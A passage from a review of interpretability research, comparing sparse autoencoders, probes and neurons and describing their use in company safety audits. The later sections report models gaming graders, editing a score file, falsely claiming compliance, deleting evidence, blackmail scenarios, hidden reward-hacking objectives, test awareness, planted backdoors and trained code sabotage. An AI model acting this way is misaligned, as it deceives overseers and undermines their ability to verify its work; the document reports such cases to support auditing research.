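The comparison disadvantaged sparse autoencoders by relying on Neuronpedia's automatic labels. If a label is wrong, the benchmark tests the feature on a concept it never represented, while the other methods learn the concept from examples. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels tend to describe particular words and miss abstract ideas. When they used the labelled examples to choose a better feature, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. Steering did not improve, which suggests that poor labels were only part of the problem.

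More than a year later, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argued in *Steering LLMs?* that better labels help steering too. Working at the Technical University of Denmark, they labelled Gemma Scope features with the tags users attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For example, they labelled a feature "baseball" if it was active throughout posts with that tag and seldom elsewhere. They kept the 50 best matches from each of eleven forums. For several forums, steering with these features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but below prompting.

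Jørgensen and Hansen developed the procedure on one layer of Gemma and got similar results on a held-out layer, so they probably did not just fit their settings to the test. But the two experiments measure different things. Wu and colleagues started with a concept and looked for a way to steer towards it, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen searched for the features that best matched any of the available tags. Their result shows that a dictionary contains some good steering directions, but not that it contains one for every concept a developer might need. They also describe steering with features as controlled damage to the model, and think it is more useful for checking what a feature means than for controlling a product.

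### Probes in difficult conditions

Sparse autoencoders might still have helped with detection when labelled data was poor. A probe trained on only a few examples can easily fit an accidental pattern. Restricting the probe to a handful of meaningful features leaves fewer such patterns to fit, so it might do better.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on 113 datasets. The tasks ranged from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence implies another. They trained probes on activations from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and repeated the main experiments on a Llama model. The sparse autoencoder probes used the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the two classes. The baselines were logistic regression (the linear probe from the start of this report) and four other standard classifiers.

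With so many methods and datasets, a sparse autoencoder would probably score best on some dataset by luck. To guard against this, Kantamneni and colleagues used validation data to pick the best method for each dataset, and only then measured its score on test data. They did this once with sparse autoencoders among the available methods and once without. When data was plentiful and balanced, they picked a sparse autoencoder for 14 of the 113 datasets, and test scores were slightly worse overall than when sparse autoencoders were excluded.

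Sparse autoencoders did no better in conditions that should have favoured them. They brought no meaningful gain at any setting when the researchers reduced the training data to as few as two examples or varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. The researchers also reversed up to half of the training labels at random. This made the held-out data unreliable too, so they tested one sparse autoencoder probe directly against logistic regression, and it again did no better.

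They also tested the probes on data that differed from the training data, such as translations. In one dataset, the task was to detect the phrase "living room" in a sentence. A single feature scored a near-perfect 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French, because it did not respond to the French phrase. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet had been active in several languages, so a well-chosen example can make features seem to generalise better than they do.

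Kantamneni and colleagues also tested a 2024 report by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic that probes on sparse autoencoder features slightly outperformed ordinary probes. The Anthropic team had used a single dataset unavailable to outsiders, and had taken each feature's highest value anywhere in the text instead of its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues also used the highest values, the share of datasets on which sparse autoencoders won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they gave the baseline a comparable advantage by letting it learn which tokens to weigh most heavily.

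The follow-up post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that sparse autoencoders repeatedly looked promising until the researchers tried hard to find a good baseline. The researchers write that they had wanted sparse autoencoders to outperform the baselines, which makes the negative result more believable.

### DeepMind's own test on harmful requests

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the Google DeepMind team behind Gemma Scope, published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. They tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on a practical safety task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. The test included prompts unlike those in the training data, because people who want to misuse a model keep finding new ways to phrase their requests. Linear probes outperformed SAEs and needed little compute. Partly because of this result, the team gave less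 priority to basic SAE research.

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that such experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, not whether sparse autoencoders serve their intended purpose. He argued that even a perfect dictionary, with a feature for every concept, might not produce a probe that copes better with unfamiliar data. He also argued that using a probe only to classify is hardly interpretability, since nobody examines the direction it finds. If such a probe beats a sparse autoencoder, the result is evidence about how much interpretability the task needs, and only partly about sparse autoencoders.

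A member of the DeepMind team replied that the test of harmful intent was one reason among several. Attempts at other tasks, such as removing knowledge from a model, had also failed. Dictionaries had missed concepts, and some of their features had stayed inactive on texts they should have matched. The successes were mostly niche or concerned discovery. The team member also thought the size of the gap mattered, because a dictionary that really contained the model's concepts should at least have come close to matching a linear probe.

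Marks's argument is a good reason not to judge a dictionary by probing alone. But a company that wants to block harmful requests has to choose a detector, and the comparison was fair for that purpose.

### Why better reconstruction did not help

Developers of sparse autoencoders had been making steady progress on their own measure, reconstruction. Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found no statistically significant improvement in probing from older to newer designs. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* suggests that reconstruction may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks researchers care about.

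One reason is that leaving out part of an activation adds to the reconstruction error according to that part's size, regardless of how much it matters. Suppose an activation is the sum of three perpendicular parts, with length 10 for the topic, 5 for the writing style and 1 for harmful intent. Its squared length is $100 + 25 + 1 = 126$. A dictionary that rebuilds the first two parts exactly and omits the third has a squared error of 1, which is less than 1% of the total. By this measure the dictionary is nearly perfect, but it is useless for detecting harmful intent. A linear probe trained on labelled examples can detect the small part despite the larger ones.

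The sparsity penalty causes a different problem, which researchers call *absorption*. Suppose the model represents the word "digital" as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for words that begin with D and one for technology. The dictionary could describe this sum with two features, at a penalty of $2\lambda$. It could also use one feature for the combined direction, which has length $\sqrt{2}$, so the penalty is about $1.41\lambda$ and the reconstruction is just as good. Training therefore favours the combined feature. The feature for words that begin with D then stays inactive on "digital", so anyone who uses it as a detector will miss that word, which the feature's name gives no reason to expect.

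Less sparse dictionaries gave better probes in Kantamneni and colleagues' tests, while the number of features made little difference. This is awkward for developers, because sparsity was supposed to make the features meaningful.

Adam Karvonen and colleagues built the benchmark SAEBench (2025) to compare sparse autoencoders on more than reconstruction. They trained over 200 autoencoders of eight kinds and scored them on eight measures, including how cleanly they separate concepts and whether they can help remove knowledge from a model. Better reconstruction did not reliably lead to better results on practical tasks. The clearest case was the Matryoshka autoencoder, which nests small feature dictionaries inside larger ones. It did slightly worse on the usual measures but separated concepts much better than the other designs, and its lead grew with dictionary size.

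MIB (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, 2025) tests interpretability methods by intervening on models. Mueller, Geiger, Wiegreffe and colleagues, mostly at universities, applied it to four tasks and five models. In one part, a method must find where a model stores an intermediate value, and the researchers test that location by swapping activations, as in causal abstraction. The best method was a trained search like the one Wu and Geiger had used on Alpaca. Sparse autoencoder features were no better than the model's raw activations.

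Geiger helped invent the winning method, so he had an interest in this result. The method also receives supervision that a sparse autoencoder does not. Neither fact explains why the sparse autoencoder gave no advantage over plain activations.

### Searching without knowing what to look for

Defenders of sparse autoencoders usually argue that all these tests start from a concept the researcher already has in mind. Researchers cannot train a probe for a problem they have not thought of, but they can look through the list of features that a sparse autoencoder learns.

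A side experiment in Kantamneni and colleagues' study supports this defence. One of their datasets was CoLA, a collection of sentences that people had labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A feature from a dictionary of a million seemed to respond to ungrammatical text. When the researchers read the sentences on which the feature and the labels disagreed, they found that the labels were often wrong. They then had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority vote disagreed with the label on 25% of them. Native speakers consulted by the dataset's creators in 2019 had disagreed with 13% of the labels.

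On the sentences where the vote contradicted CoLA, this single feature was considerably more accurate than logistic regression, because the regression was trained on CoLA's labels, including the faulty ones. The autoencoder was trained without labels, although the researchers used them to pick out the feature.

In a dataset of human and AI writing, another feature scored 0.82 but mainly responded to punctuation. The researchers found that AI texts more often ended in a full stop, while human texts more often ended in a space. A classifier could therefore do well on this dataset without learning anything about writing style.

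In both cases the researchers later found that logistic regression could have led them to the same discovery. That weakens the case for sparse autoencoders but does not remove it. The researchers noticed the problems through features first, partly because Neuronpedia already had examples and descriptions to read. Someone who tries a baseline after learning the answer knows what to look for, while a researcher exploring an unfamiliar dataset does not. But the descriptions can mislead, as with a feature that identified Italian places almost perfectly but had the automatic description "names of researchers and scientific authors".

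A fair test would ask two groups to find an unknown fault in the same model and give only one group sparse autoencoders. Marks mentions an exercise of this kind at Anthropic, in which searching the training data by meaning proved a good alternative to sparse autoencoders.

Marks attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to finding problems nobody anticipated. He hopes for more from cases where the researcher knows the problem but has no data that isolates it. Suppose a classifier predicts people's professions from biographies and uses gender as a clue, and in the training data every nurse is a woman and every professor a man. No amount of this data shows which clue the classifier uses, but a researcher who can recognise the features for gender can still remove them. Marks and his colleagues had done this successfully with sparse autoencoders. Other researchers then found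 that deleting gendered words also worked well, and Marks accepts that the task was easier than he had thought.

### Who tested whose methods

University researchers did much of the checking, but company researchers also helped find the faults. Kantamneni and Engels were at MIT and did their study through MATS, with Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, as senior author. Wu and colleagues thanked him for suggestions on how to select features. DeepMind's own team published its negative result within weeks of Kantamneni and Engels's study, and work on the two ran in parallel.

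DeepMind had also trained Gemma Scope, the set of dictionaries that most of these studies used. Without it, each group would have needed to train its own, and defenders could have blamed a bad result on poor training. By contrast, nobody outside Anthropic could rerun the company's favourable test of features as classifiers, because the dataset was not public. By 2026 the positions had partly reversed, with two university researchers in Denmark defending a tool that the company behind it had largely stopped trying to improve.

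### Whether neurons mix unrelated concepts

Researchers had turned to sparse autoencoders because neurons seemed impossible to interpret. In October 2023 Anthropic said that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. Barez and colleagues still presented this as the standard view in November 2026, after several groups had challenged it.

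Anthropic found an early sign that the problem depended on a network's design. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* reported that changing the function inside each neuron raised the share of neurons that a person could quickly explain from 35% to 60%. The improvement may have been partly an illusion, because the change could have made other features harder to find.

In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a behaviour involves about as few neurons as sparse autoencoder features, so they could trace circuits through the neurons themselves. Two of the four researchers had led AxBench. The finding matters for groups with little money because cross-layer transcoders are expensive to train, while neurons are already part of the model.

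Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) drew wide attention. In it, he rejects a view he had helped establish. In 2019 he and Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a feature for cars seemed to spread into several neurons for dogs. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature in spare capacity among the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads this combination of neurons, and that he knows of no other circuit of this kind.

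He also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its design, keeping its size and training data the same. He had found almost no neurons he could interpret in the original network's last layer, but 99% to 100% of those in the retrained network's last layer were easy to interpret. He then trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. Neurons in the small networks covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds of car. If superposition were the explanation, the small networks should have packed unrelated concepts together.

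The earlier example of a single neuron and four equally common inputs, A to D, shows why training might prefer this. Suppose this time that A and B lead to the same token, C to a second and D to a third. If the neuron comes on for A and B, the model predicts perfectly half the time and guesses between two tokens the other half, so its average loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0 + \tfrac{1}{2} \ln 2 \approx 0.35$$

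If the neuron comes on for A and C, the model can only split its prediction evenly between two tokens every time, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training thus favours grouping the related inputs. The example does not cover the case where no related inputs remain to be grouped, which is the case superposition was meant to explain.

For language models, Cammarata relies on an audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. He treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units, called poles. Roughly 90% of the poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Many apparent mixtures of functions came from a single function broadening step by step. For example, a neuron for the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

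These numbers look very different from those of 2023. In Bricken and colleagues' small model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and a project that Cammarata began at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Both the models and the tools have changed since then, so nobody can tell from the figures alone how much neurons themselves have improved. Cammarata calls the audit preliminary. He says the share depends on how many of a neuron's weak activations are included and what counts as a single job, and that he gave a number mainly because early readers wanted one.

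Treating a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles also affects the result. If the two poles have unrelated meanings, each can be clean on its own, but under the older standard the neuron mixes two concepts.

### Predicting what a neuron will do

Cammarata and four colleagues at Goodfire followed the essay with a more technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026). They examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, which divides the neurons in each layer into groups and uses only a few groups for any one token. On each token, the researchers removed the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the selected groups. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%, so a small share of the neurons does most of the computation for any one token.

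AI agents then studied individual neurons and wrote a short description of each. Given only the description, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description undid 73% of the repairable damage that removing the neuron had caused. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text, much as Cammarata and Olah had generated images to activate a curve detector.

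The 95% figure is less impressive than it looks, because the comparison was with random text. A passage about Colorado is much easier to tell from a random passage than from one about Utah. The simulation and the written texts are better evidence, since both require more than a vague description. Tigges and colleagues also concede that some neurons do mix concepts.

Two researchers at Anthropic, one of them in its fellows programme, approached the question from the other side. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to the model instead of what activates it. The output of an MLP is a sum over its neurons,

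$$\text{MLP}(h) = \sum_j a_j(h)\, v_j$$

where $a_j(h)$ is the activation of neuron $j$ and $v_j$ is a fixed direction. However varied the inputs that activate a neuron, it always adds some multiple of the same direction. In this sense each neuron is a steering vector that the model itself switches on.

One neuron in Llama 3.1 shows how a description of what activates a neuron can miss its effect on the output. The neuron is active for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of John's Gospel. In both cases it raises the score of "John", though the two topics alone make it look like a typical mixture of unrelated concepts. An automatic description of what activates the neuron did not mention the name.

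Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact. So facts are spread across many neurons, as Hase and colleagues' results had suggested, but researchers can still interpret the individual neurons.

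The older claim is therefore partly right, since many neurons do respond to inputs that seem to a reader to have little in common. But the newer evidence suggests that this does not make neurons impossible to understand.

### Neurons compared with trained methods

Researchers had asked in 2025 whether sparse autoencoders were useful, and the same question applies to readable neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested neurons of open-weight models as detectors and as steering vectors. A Claude agent or a simple search chose the neurons from their descriptions, the texts that activated them most and what they added to the output, so choosing them required no task-specific training or labelled examples.

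Neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They are therefore useful mainly when labels are unavailable, such as when a new kind of misuse first appears. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. But prompting scored higher than every trained method in AxBench, so this result does not make neurons a replacement for prompting.

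The more distinctive results came from comparing a model's neurons before and after further training. Shone and Dunlap used models in which other people had deliberately planted hidden faults, such as a *backdoor*, which makes a model misbehave when a particular trigger appears. The further training mostly reused what neurons already did, so the neurons that changed gave an auditor clues to the hidden behaviour. Shone and Dunlap also examined models that developers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the forgetting methods seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Testing a model only by asking it questions could miss this, and a company that relied on such a test might release a model whose dangerous knowledge others could recover.

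### Objections to the case for neurons

In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the LessWrong contributor inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the main measurement from Goodfire's study on 23 other open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The measurement is the share of neurons a model must keep on each token to limit the rise in its loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 models, which use all their neurons for every token, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest. Even the lower figure is nearly three times the 7.8% that Goodfire reported for its mixture-of-experts model.

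The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest because it has far more neurons overall. Explaining an answer completely therefore requires reading more neurons as models grow, even if every neuron is clear. This is a serious problem for ambitious interpretability, but it doesn't contradict the finding that each neuron has a describable function.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raised a different concern. People worry about large models partly because they may behave unexpectedly in unfamiliar situations, so the choice of texts used to study a neuron matters a great deal. Outsiders also don't know whether the results carry over to frontier companies' models with unpublished designs, though the writer expects that at least some will. Tigges and colleagues tested their descriptions against a very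 large collection of text, but a rare second role could still be absent from it or too weak to notice.

Evidence also conflicts on whether dictionary features match individual neurons. According to a summary in *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026), Cammarata found that sparse autoencoders mostly produced copies of existing neurons. In Claude 3 Sonnet, however, Templeton and colleagues found no closely matching neuron in earlier layers for most of the features they tested. The two studies used different models and methods of comparison, and nobody has yet run both comparisons on the same network.

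*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) raises the most general objection, which applies to neurons, sparse autoencoders and steering vectors. It questions the assumption that a direction in a model's activations has a fixed meaning. Hewitt, who had devised control tasks for probes in 2019 and was now at Columbia University, trained one steering vector that made a model perform four different tasks depending on how strongly he applied it. He also trained two vectors that each made the model perform one task, but when he added them together, the model performed an unrelated third task.

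Hewitt trained these vectors to have this property, so they do not show that a typical neuron behaves this way. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons keep roughly the same meaning across layers, which is some evidence that many neurons do not behave this way. But Hewitt's result does show that later layers can respond to one direction in several unrelated ways, and that an intervention can have effects that a readable label does not predict. He advises safety researchers to rely on rigorous tests of what works.

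## Safety results from inside the companies, 2025 to 2026

The benchmarks of 2025 compared interpretability methods on tasks with known answers. Researchers inside the frontier companies had to decide whether a new model was safe to release, or find out why a model had misbehaved, often without a known answer to check against. That makes it hard to tell how much they gained by examining the model's activations.

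### A model with a secret motive

In March 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic got around this problem by training a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue a hidden objective, so they already knew what it was. They then asked four teams to find it, and called this set-up an auditing game.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, describes how researchers gave a language model the hidden objective of pleasing the *reward model*, which scores a language model's answers during training. The researchers first added documents about an invented University of Oxford paper to the model's training text. The invented paper listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. They then trained the model to exploit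 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Anyone might notice a single habit, such as putting chocolate in an odd recipe, but the one motive behind dozens of these habits was hard to find.

Three of the four teams found the model's hidden objective. The team that failed could only talk to the model, while the others also had its weights and training data. So access clearly mattered, but the result is only weak evidence about how much interpretability helped, because the successful teams could search the training data as well as use sparse autoencoders.

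Trenton Bricken and colleagues then replaced the human teams with an AI agent. The agent could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, including the documents about the Oxford paper. It failed when the autoencoder's training data left those documents out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore worry that the autoencoder may have mainly been a complicated way to search for incriminating data. A company can search its own data in simpler ways, and the training data of a model that became misaligned by accident may contain no such documents.

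### The tests that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised

Anthropic next examined a model it was about to release. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, its September 2025 report on the model's testing, describes 100 artificial scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. In one, the model learns that a compliance scan may expose its own misconduct and that it could delete the evidence without leaving a record. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, took a misaligned action in about 11% of the scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 took none, but in over 80% of the scenarios it wrote that the situation looked like a test.

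The simplest remedy is to discard the runs in which the model mentions that it might be in a test, and count bad behaviour in the rest. This works only if the model always writes down such suspicions, so Anthropic's researchers looked for unwritten ones.

Anthropic's researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a version of Sonnet 4.5 from partway through the later stages of training, then compared how active its features were in an early version and in the final one. OpenAI had also compared features before and after training in its 2025 study of emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour from narrow training. On several of the misalignment tests Anthropic used, features for fake or fictional content were among the ten whose activity had increased most. Yet the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that Sonnet 4.5 was no better than earlier models at recognising tests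 when asked directly. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that the model could already recognise tests early in these stages and came to rely on that ability more.

To measure the effect on behaviour, the researchers subtracted steering vectors pointing towards "fictional" or "test" at every token. Four vectors came from pairs of prompts such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". Another ten were features from the sparse autoencoder.

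| Model | Misaligned actions in the 100 scenarios |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, unchanged | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.5, random features subtracted | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.5, most awareness vectors subtracted | 0–5% |
| Sonnet 4.5, most effective vectors subtracted | 8–9% |
| Sonnet 4 | About 11% |

The 8% misalignment rate for Sonnet 4.5 comes from the most effective of 14 vectors, so it should not be read as the model's true rate. Even for a vector chosen in advance, 8 bad actions in 100 scenarios would be consistent with a true rate from about 4% to 15%. Results also varied a lot between tests. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, subtraction raised Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned actions from zero to a few percent, compared with over 40% for Sonnet 4. In scenarios about financial crime, Sonnet 4.5's rate stayed at zero.

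The vectors may also have contained more than evaluation awareness. If a vector also encoded ethical behaviour, subtracting it would remove both. Anthropic considers this less likely because the prompt pairs do not mention good or bad conduct, but cannot rule it out. Steering may also have impaired the model's reasoning. In the compliance scan scenario, the steered model deleted the files without discussing the decision, which was unusual. Steering with random features caused no misaligned actions, which is evidence against this explanation, although it also reduced mentions of testing by less.

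The same scenario shows why discarding runs is not enough. The unsteered model had refused to delete the files and had not mentioned a test, but subtracting an awareness vector made it delete them. Anthropic also ran each of the 100 scenarios ten times on an earlier version of the model. When the model did not mention a test, the activity of the awareness features predicted misbehaviour slightly better than chance, so these features explain only a small part of the difference between good and bad runs.

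Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness accounted for some, but not all, of the improvement over earlier models. It released Sonnet 4.5, called for more realistic tests and recommended that similar internal audits become standard before a release. The audit meets this report's criterion for safety relevance because it found a weakness in Anthropic's tests that the simpler method would have missed. Researchers could check the technique better on a model if they already knew how it behaved outside tests. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a project of this kind at MATS, using models trained to act differently when they are being evaluated.

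### Turning activations into text

Anthropic's auditors had to interpret long lists of features when they used sparse autoencoders. Fraser-Taliente, then a fellow at the company, invented the *natural language autoencoder*, which produces ordinary text instead. His co-authors included Kantamneni and Marks, who had been on opposite sides of the dispute over sparse autoencoders. Slava Chalnev, an independent researcher, developed a closely related method at about the same time.

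Like a sparse autoencoder, it has two halves, but each half is a language model that starts as a copy of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives an activation $a$ in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description $z$ of a few hundred tokens. The *reconstructor*, $R$, reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training reduces the average error

$$L = \text{mean}\, \|a - R(z)\|^2$$

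For each activation, the verbalizer writes several descriptions, and the reconstructor estimates the activation from each one. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that lead to small errors, whether or not they are true. The reconstructor learns from the same pairs of descriptions and activations. Suppose the activation is $(0.6, 0.8)$. If the reconstructor turns one description into $(0.8, 0.6)$, the squared error is $0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08$. If it turns another into $(1, 0)$, the error is $0.16 + 0.64 = 0.8$, so training favors the first description.

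The reconstruction error can be low even when the description is unreadable, and early attempts sometimes degenerated into garbled text that the reconstructor could still decode. The researchers now begin by training both halves on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. After this stage, the reconstructions typically explain 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raises the share to between 60% and 80%.

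The two halves could still have developed a private code within normal-looking sentences. To check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the text. But the opening summaries may have left a bias that is harder to detect, because they trained the verbalizer on one model's assumptions about what another would be thinking.

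### What the descriptions found in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method in early 2026 while auditing Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation, the descriptions referred to Russian before the user had mentioned vodka, the first word that might have suggested the language. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

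The model seemed to be searching for signs of the user's "real" native language. The researchers guessed that it had learned this from faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They then found such examples. Someone could have searched for English prompts with answers in other languages without examining any activations, but the researchers got the idea from the descriptions.

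In another case, the researchers rigged Opus 4.6's calculator to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had already worked out the answer and relied on that instead of the calculator, and circuit tracing supported this. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

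A more worrying example came from the next model, Claude Mythos Preview. In one training task, it was told not to use macros (small reusable pieces of code). It used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it had not. The descriptions referred to misleading a grader, although the model had written nothing about doing so.

To test whether such descriptions relate to a model's behaviour, the researchers edited them. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while its prompt stated that even numbers earned a reward, and it almost always gave an even one. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's description, ran both versions through the reconstructor and used the difference between the outputs as a steering vector. This vector made the model give odd numbers more often than a random vector did, which is causal evidence that the description captured something the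 model was using. However, the even answers depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce the result through Anthropic's public interface.

### The auditing game without the training data

The auditing game was a test with a known answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 various tools for finding the hidden motive. They trained the natural language autoencoder only on general data, which did not include the documents about the Oxford paper.

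Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the agent, without access to the model's training data, found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with the new method and in under 3% without it. Typically, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then found a description that mentioned known biases of reward models. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They had features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the motive that connected those habits.

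This is a clear improvement on the earlier tools, but the agent still failed in at least 85% of its attempts. The new method did not help the agent find significantly more of the odd habits. Its results also depended on the layer, since the output of autoencoders trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models. A language model graded the agent's reports, which adds some uncertainty. The researchers thought the original grading rules gave too little credit for evidence from a model's internals, so they added a clause to reward it. They had a reasonable case for the change, but it favoured the method they were testing.

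When the agent could use the simpler alternative of searching the early training data, which included the invented paper, it often found the motive almost at once, and the new method brought no benefit. When it could also search the later training data, it did worse because it mostly searched there, and the descriptions helped again. The new method is most useful when the agent can't search the training data or searches the wrong part of it.

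### How far to trust a description

The researchers also measured unspoken evaluation awareness. In each transcript, they described the model's activations at 50 random tokens from its answers. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if at least one description referred to a test. By this measure, Opus 4.6 showed awareness on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions, though it never mentioned its suspicion in the second test. The figure was under 1% for ordinary conversations with users.

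These percentages depend heavily on the rule of counting a transcript after a single hit. If the method wrongly detected awareness at one token in a thousand, the share of transcripts with at least one false alarm would be

$$1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 4.9\%$$

The percentages are therefore better for comparing tests than for estimating how often a model recognises one. The researchers checked the measure by making changes that should affect how likely the model was to suspect a test. The measure rose when they steered the model towards evaluation awareness and fell when they steered it away. More realistic prompts lowered it or left it unchanged. But on a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the measure was lower than the share of transcripts in which the model openly mentioned a test, evidently because the 50 sampled tokens missed many of these passages.

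Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a researcher could also just ask the model whether the transcript came from a test, and that a linear probe might work too. They prefer their method because a direct question can lead the model to make new inferences, and a deceptive model might lie. Both arguments are plausible, but a comparison of all three methods would be stronger evidence.

The greatest weakness is that the descriptions can contain invented details. For example, descriptions of a poem about a rabbit and a carrot included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. The researchers found false claims about the text at a substantial rate, and further training did not reduce that rate. Claims about the general theme were right more often than names and quotations, and a claim repeated at neighbouring tokens was more likely to be true. The researchers therefore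 look for recurring themes and confirm them by other means.

Outside researchers can check a claim about the text by reading it, but nobody can check a claim about the model's reasoning this way. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives the example of a description that refers to dogs when the text is a baking recipe. The description is probably wrong, but an outside researcher can't rule out that the model's computation did involve dogs.

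Finally, the method takes a lot of compute to run. Each description can be up to 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript could require generating as many as 5 million tokens. Training is more affordable. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, the reinforcement learning stage took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips. That is 576 chip hours, or about $1,700 at the $3 an hour assumed earlier. A university group could afford this on an open-weight model.

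### Words a model might go on to say

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (July 2026) describes the *J-lens*, a quicker way to read a model's unspoken content. For every word in the model's vocabulary, the J-lens finds the direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to say that word later. The name refers to the Jacobian, which measures how small changes in the activations affect the output. Anthropic calls the patterns the J-lens finds the J-space. The J-lens gives researchers only a list of single words, so it can't produce a made-up story as a verbalizer can.

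Anthropic has documented several uses for safety. In the blackmail test, the model reads emails revealing that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Sonnet 4.5 never blackmailed anyone, but "fake" and "fictional" appeared in its J-space before it wrote anything. When the researchers removed such patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. This result agrees with the earlier steering results and is open to the same objections.

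During the audit of Opus 4.6, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance but edited the score file instead. "Manipulation" appeared in the J-space as the model typed the false values. Anyone who saw the edit could have caught the cheating, so the J-lens mainly added evidence about intent. The method was more clearly useful with a model that Anthropic's researchers had trained to sabotage code, because "secretly" and "fraud" appeared in its J-space at the start of answers to ordinary requests, even when those answers looked harmless. The unmodified model showed nothing similar. The summary gives no error rates for either use, so a company could not yet tell how often such words would appear in the J-space of a harmless model.

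### Probes in Gemini and Claude

Companies also need detectors that check every user request, and probes, an older tool, have been more successful at this. Google DeepMind uses probes on Gemini to detect people who want help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments that led to them. Engels and Nanda had also worked on Kantamneni's study of probes.

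A probe uses activations that Gemini has already computed, which makes it over 10,000 times cheaper than having a second language model read each request. A second model as capable as the first could double the cost of the service.

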